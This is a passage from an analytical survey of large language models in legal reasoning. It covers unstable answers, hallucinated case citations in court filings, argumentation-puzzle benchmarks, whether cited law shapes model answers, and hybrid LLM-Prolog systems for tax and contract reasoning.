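The newest of the three models dates from April 2025, so the grades are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Citations were still a weak point for GPT-5.6 in the CROSSLEX test, but that result does not measure how often the model invented laws, because a mismatched citation may refer to a real law.

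### Different answers to the same question

A model that states the law correctly may still give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 federal appeals cases decided two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 change the names and summarise each case as three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. The question for each case was which party should win.

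Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put each question to three models 20 times, in identical wording and at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and at 0 it should always choose the most likely one. A model counted as unstable on a question if it did not pick the same party all 20 times. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They also tried o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28%). Its temperature is fixed at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

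Nobody outside the companies can say for certain why the answers vary at temperature 0. One likely reason is that computers round when they add long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, that tiny change can affect which one the model picks, and that word then affects the rest of the answer.

Instability, where a model gives opposite answers to the same question, is a different fault from hallucination because both answers can be defensible. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In one free-speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial activity went further than necessary. The models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it did not, much as judges might. Mik also notes in *Caveat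 Lector* (2024) that a legal question may have several viable answers. Conversely, a model can hallucinate without being unstable if it invents the same case every time.

This is also why Dahl and colleagues could treat a contradiction as proof of a hallucination, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not. Two conflicting accounts of a case's procedural history cannot both be true, but whether a restriction goes too far is a matter of judgment.

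Still, a client whose case depends on the answer would want to know that the model might have given the opposite answer a minute later. Asking 20 times and taking the majority answer would make the result more stable but not necessarily better, because the models agreed with the real court only 46% to 54% of the time. Split answers from one model are also not a reliable sign that a case is close, because the models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, though that is more than the roughly 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated (500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504). The questions were also hard by design, so instability is probably much less common on routine questions.

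### Cases in court

The best-known case of invented law is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers filed a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. (Dahl and colleagues later found that their models usually answered yes when asked whether a case existed.) In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

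Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has collected such cases since April 2025. His database contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

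The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may be because some recent cases haven't been found yet. The four numbers add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin must have found many of the other 254 later, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

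The database proves that invented law reaches real courts and that people suffer for it, but it cannot show how often AI gets the law wrong. That rate would be the number of filings with hallucinated material divided by the number of filings prepared with AI, and nobody knows either number. For example, 400 bad filings in a quarter would mean a rate of 1% if people had used AI for 40,000 filings, but 0.01% if they had used it for four million. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, but his count leaves out errors that a lawyer corrected before filing, that nobody noticed, or that a court did not write about.

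It probably also misses some kinds of error more than others. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Opposing lawyers and judges are more likely to overlook these errors than a nonexistent case.

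## Whether symbolic methods are still needed: arguments, experiments and hybrid systems

A program that runs written rules applies only the rules people have given it, and the same facts always produce the same answer. LLMs offer neither guarantee, but invented cases and unstable answers may become rarer as models improve. The more lasting argument for symbolic methods is about reasons, and it has three premises:

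- People must be able to inspect a legal decision and challenge it.
- The reasons an LLM gives may not be what produced its answer.
- In a symbolic program the reasons do produce the answer, so a person who disproves one of them can see whether the result still holds.

In his 2023 address, Bex argued that purely data-driven methods do not always suit legal decisions, which have to be "transparent, contestable and in line with the law". He also asked why anyone should learn correlations when explicit rules already exist. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (T.Y.S.S., Ashley and colleagues, 2024) argues that, besides a predicted outcome, lawyers need a justification that can survive an appeal and public scrutiny. The paper reviews attempts to get such justifications from prediction models by highlighting the passages that influenced their predictions. At best, the highlights matched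 the passages experts chose only moderately well, although the experts did not always agree with each other either.

In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, Verheij warned against mistaking a correct answer for understanding. IBM's Watson had recognised the legal concept of eminent domain from the description "the power to take private property for public use". Verheij wrote a simple script that found the same answer by looking up the description through Google and Wikipedia, but small, irrelevant changes to a description could make the script fail.

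These researchers all wanted to combine expert knowledge with learned models rather than go back to rules alone. Verheij called for "hybrid critical discussion systems", which would build and test competing views of a case.

### Objections

The oldest objection to symbolic methods is that modelling an area of law takes a great deal of expert work. T.Y.S.S. and colleagues accept this, but they expect LLMs to do part of the work. In 2024 they considered it an open question whether LLMs could turn large bodies of law into correct rules. Newer models seem to be better at writing such code. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes earlier work on laws and insurance contracts in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, wrote much more accurate Prolog queries than GPT-4o.

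Another objection is that rules contain open-ended terms. Somebody has to decide whether a misleading advertisement counts as "deception" before a program can use that fact. Verheij, who trained as a mathematician, found this step "surprisingly and unpleasantly underspecified" when he took law school exams. If the dispute is about what a term covers, a logical derivation that assumes the term applies leaves out the hardest part.

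Rule-based explanations can also be unclear. Bex concedes that symbolic systems are not "inherently explainable", because a complex set of rules allows many explanations of one result. His team had to choose which kind of explanation to show people who reported fraud to the Dutch police. In an experiment with more than 1,700 participants, the system classified a case as probably not criminal fraud and advised against filing a report. Of the participants who received no explanation, 40–60% filed a report anyway, compared with 20–35% of those who received one.

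Bex concludes that explanations increase trust. But the experiment did not test whether people could tell a good explanation from a bad one, and a fluent explanation from an LLM might persuade them just as well. The effect also depends on the user. Explanations made hardly any difference to police dispatchers who used a program that predicts a fleeing suspect's route.

### The lying-witness puzzle

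The objection that matters most in the long run is that newer models reason better. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, tested this with puzzles that a program generates from argument attack graphs. The program varies the names, the statements and the size of the puzzle, so a model cannot simply have memorised the answers. Every puzzle comes with an instruction to believe a witness unless somebody else testifies that the witness is lying. For example:

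- Alice says that the train is late.
- Bob says that Alice is lying.
- Charlie says that Alice is lying.
- Dan says that Charlie is lying.

Nobody accuses Dan or Bob, so their testimony stands. Dan's testimony defeats Charlie's, and Bob's defeats Alice's, so we should not believe that the train is late. GPT-4o got this wrong, reasoning from Dan to Charlie to Alice and leaving Bob out. When the researchers listed the same statements in reverse order, it answered correctly.

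The simplest puzzles are chains in which each witness accuses the one before. Alice is believable exactly when the number of witnesses, including her, is odd. In the branching puzzles, several chains of accusers lead to Alice, and she is believable only if every chain has an even number of accusers. In the example, Charlie and Dan form a chain of two, but Bob forms a chain of one, so Alice is not believable.

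| | Chains, accuracy | Branching, accuracy | Branching, MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 51.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 86.8% | 48.7 |
| Always answering "no" | 48.0% | 91.2% | 0 |

The right answer is "yes" in only 8.85% of the branching puzzles, so always answering "no" would be more accurate than either model. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the answers track the right ones, from 0 for answers unrelated to them to 100 for a perfect score. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did some of the reasoning, though far from all of it. GPT-4o's main fault was treating the first witness as truthful too readily. It did poorly on all but the shortest of the chains with an even number of witnesses.

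OpenAI's o1-preview correctly solved all 75 chains it tried, and in some answers it identified the odd-even pattern. Steging and colleagues then gave it 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. It solved 240 of them, and in all 22 errors it accepted testimony from a witness that it should not have accepted.

These models date from 2024, and Steging and colleagues expected that newer ones might solve the puzzles. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview is a good reason not to treat the errors as a permanent limit of LLMs. A few lines of ordinary code would solve every puzzle, but only because the puzzles state exactly who accuses whom. Real witnesses contradict each other in vaguer ways, and someone has to decide whether Bob means that Alice lied or that she misread the timetable.

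### Whether the cited law affects the answer

A model can reach the right answer and name the right law without the law having affected its answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested for this by changing the law while keeping the facts of a case the same. For example, they asked whether a state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then asked the same about Article 3, which prohibits torture. They told the models to name the law they relied on, and the models did so in 67% to 100% of their answers.

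The table shows how often the answer changed. Each range runs from the least to the most sensitive model.

| Material | What changed | All cases | Cases where the right answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights cases | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31–59% | 21–53% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Subject: criminal procedure to economic activity | 30–77% | 33–67% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual duty to another | 43–50% | 50–67% |
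| Excerpts from US decisions | Name of the cited case to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% | not tested |

The figures for all cases are hard to interpret because swapping the article also changes the question. If the state violated neither article, the correct answer is "no violation" both times. The last column therefore includes only cases where the correct answer changed. A model that answered both questions correctly would have changed its answer in every one of these cases, and no model came close to doing so.

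That still does not prove that the models did not use the law. A model that wrongly finds torture in a privacy case also gives the same answer twice, so ordinary mistakes lower the figures too. Some of the changes must be noise, since merely rewording the question about Article 8 changed 14–23% of the answers. The test with "Doe v. Roe" is weaker evidence, because the rest of the excerpt may contain enough law for a model to choose the right answer without the case name.

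The samples were small, with 30 cases per model in each main test and at most 12 in the last column for the confidentiality agreements. The seven models were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (numerical weights), so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. The results do show that naming a statute in an answer is poor evidence that the statute determined the answer.

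One could reply that judges have the same problem, since a judge's written reasons may not be what moved her, and an appeal court reviews those reasons rather than her actual thinking. By that standard, an LLM's answer is acceptable if the reasons it gives support the result, whatever happened inside the model. But then somebody competent has to check the reasons in every case, and the Dutch police wanted a program because they had to check all their fraud reports by hand. An expert can check explicit rules once, and after that only the facts differ from case to case.

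Another option is to look for the reasons inside the model. Zhang and Ashley, whose classifiers could identify all 26 trade-secret factors from the activations of three small open models, also searched for single features that match a factor. A feature here is a pattern of activation that a separate program has learned to pick out. The best feature for each factor scored between 0.86 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. A lawyer could in principle use such features to check, for example, whether a model had detected a nondisclosure agreement.

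The method is not ready for that. Like the full activations, the features may reflect wording more than legal meaning. In the smallest model, feature 20148 was the best match for both F16 (others could reverse-engineer the product) and F25 (the defendant did so), which a lawyer would need to tell apart.

### How hybrid systems work

A hybrid system uses an LLM to handle the language and a symbolic program to do the legal reasoning. Judging by summaries from the SMU Centre for Digital Law, all three keynotes at ICAIL 2026 touched on what such systems need or where they might be used. Weixing Shen of Tsinghua University argued that reliable legal AI must be built on structured legal knowledge and logic. Justice Aidan Xu of the Singapore High Court spoke about the benefits and risks of AI in the courts. Ken Satoh made the most direct case for hybrids in his talk on combining LLMs with Prolog.

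*PROLEG* describes Satoh's programming language for legal rules, which stores general rules and their exceptions separately. This separation could help with clauses beginning "provided that", which caused two of the three errors by the winning LLM system in COLIEE's 2026 bar exam task.

Tax law provides a simple example of the whole process. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, use the question "How much tax should Alice pay in 2015?" The system answers it in three steps:

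1. An LLM reads the description of Alice's circumstances and writes them down as Prolog facts.
2. It turns the question into a query, roughly `owes_tax(alice, 2015, Tax)`, in which "Tax" stands for the unknown amount.
3. Prolog applies the rules of the tax statute to the facts and finds the amount, $14,000.

The rules can come from people or from the LLM. Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce results from a 2025 study by Jurayj and others that tried both. The system gave no answer if its code failed a check, so the percentages for the hybrids do not add up to 100:

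| Model | LLM alone | Hybrid, LLM writes the rules | Hybrid, people wrote the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong | 50 right, 2 wrong |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong | 68 right, 7 wrong |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74 right, 26 wrong | 38 right, 10 wrong | 19 right, 2 wrong |

Given 100 such questions from a tax adviser, GPT-5 alone would answer all of them and get 24 wrong. The hybrid with rules written by people would answer 52, get two of those wrong and leave 48 for the adviser. The hybrid is the better choice when a wrong tax return is expensive, unless the adviser has no time for the remaining questions. With o3, both hybrids gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the model alone.

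Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed the numbers in the statutes and cases to make new questions. They found that contamination had inflated the LLMs' scores and that hybrids handled the changes better. However, the hybrids had an advantage, because they used the same human-written Prolog rules that the researchers ran to calculate the right answers. A hybrid could therefore go wrong only in translating the case or the question, while an LLM on its own also had to interpret the statute.

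### Errors in the extraction step

A logic program applies its rules correctly even when the facts it receives are wrong. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) describe a commercial system from their company, Delos AI. An LLM translates each contract into a graph of rules once. For each transaction, a small LLM then picks the relevant clause and supplies the facts, and ordinary code calculates the result. On 400 simulated transactions under four real contracts, the system was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.2, the best of the LLMs that read the whole contract each time.

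Almost all the hybrid's advantage came from complicated contracts. On an energy contract with one simple formula, GPT-5.2 scored 99% and the hybrid 100%. On a transport contract with 76 possible combinations of conditions and price brackets, GPT-5.2 scored 46% and the hybrid 98%. The LLMs rarely got the arithmetic wrong and more often applied the wrong condition, such as the rate for a different weight class.

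The hybrid made two errors, both by the small LLM, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out some of the facts. This is a company's test of its own product on four contracts, so the exact percentages may not hold for other contracts, although lawyers and other experts did interpret the contracts separately for the answer key. Also, if the LLM misreads a clause when it first translates the contract, the mistake will recur with every later invoice.

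An experiment by Satoh's research group shows how much a bad extraction step can harm the results. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) uses invented credit card applications and ten factors, such as a stable job or a limited credit history. An LLM reads each earlier case and decides whether it is relevant, meaning that all its factors also occur in the new application. A symbolic program then works out the result from the cases the LLM selected.

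Suppose the bank rejects applications by default. It once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It approved another with a limited credit history and too little income, but also a long and stable employment record. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approved case is not relevant, because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the employment record, so the program rejects the application. If the LLM wrongly marks the approved case as relevant, the program approves the application, even though its logic is just as sound as before.

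With GPT-4o and rejection as the default, the hybrid got 24% of the outcomes right when the new application had six factors, compared with 54% for a plain prompt. With all ten factors, the hybrid got 98% right and the plain prompt 18%. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows.

A less flattering explanation for part of that result is that the LLM tended to call too many cases relevant. This causes many errors with six factors, when only about one in 16 earlier cases is relevant, but none with all ten, when every earlier case is. The outcome counted as correct was also whatever the symbolic method would produce from perfect facts, so an LLM given a plain prompt could be marked down for a sensible alternative, such as weighing the good factors against the bad ones.

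The Dutch police system also combines text extraction with formal arguments, but it finds most of its facts with fixed text patterns instead of an LLM. A pattern that matches "paid" will miss "I transferred the money" unless somebody has added that wording. The miss is consistent, so a developer can find the gap and fix it. An LLM can handle far more ways of describing the same events, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

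The police system makes up for some of its gaps by asking the complainant about missing facts that could still change the result. A system with an LLM could do the same, and could also show people the extracted facts before it applies the rules. Most fraud victims could not check whether Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code was applied correctly, but they could check a fact such as whether they had paid.
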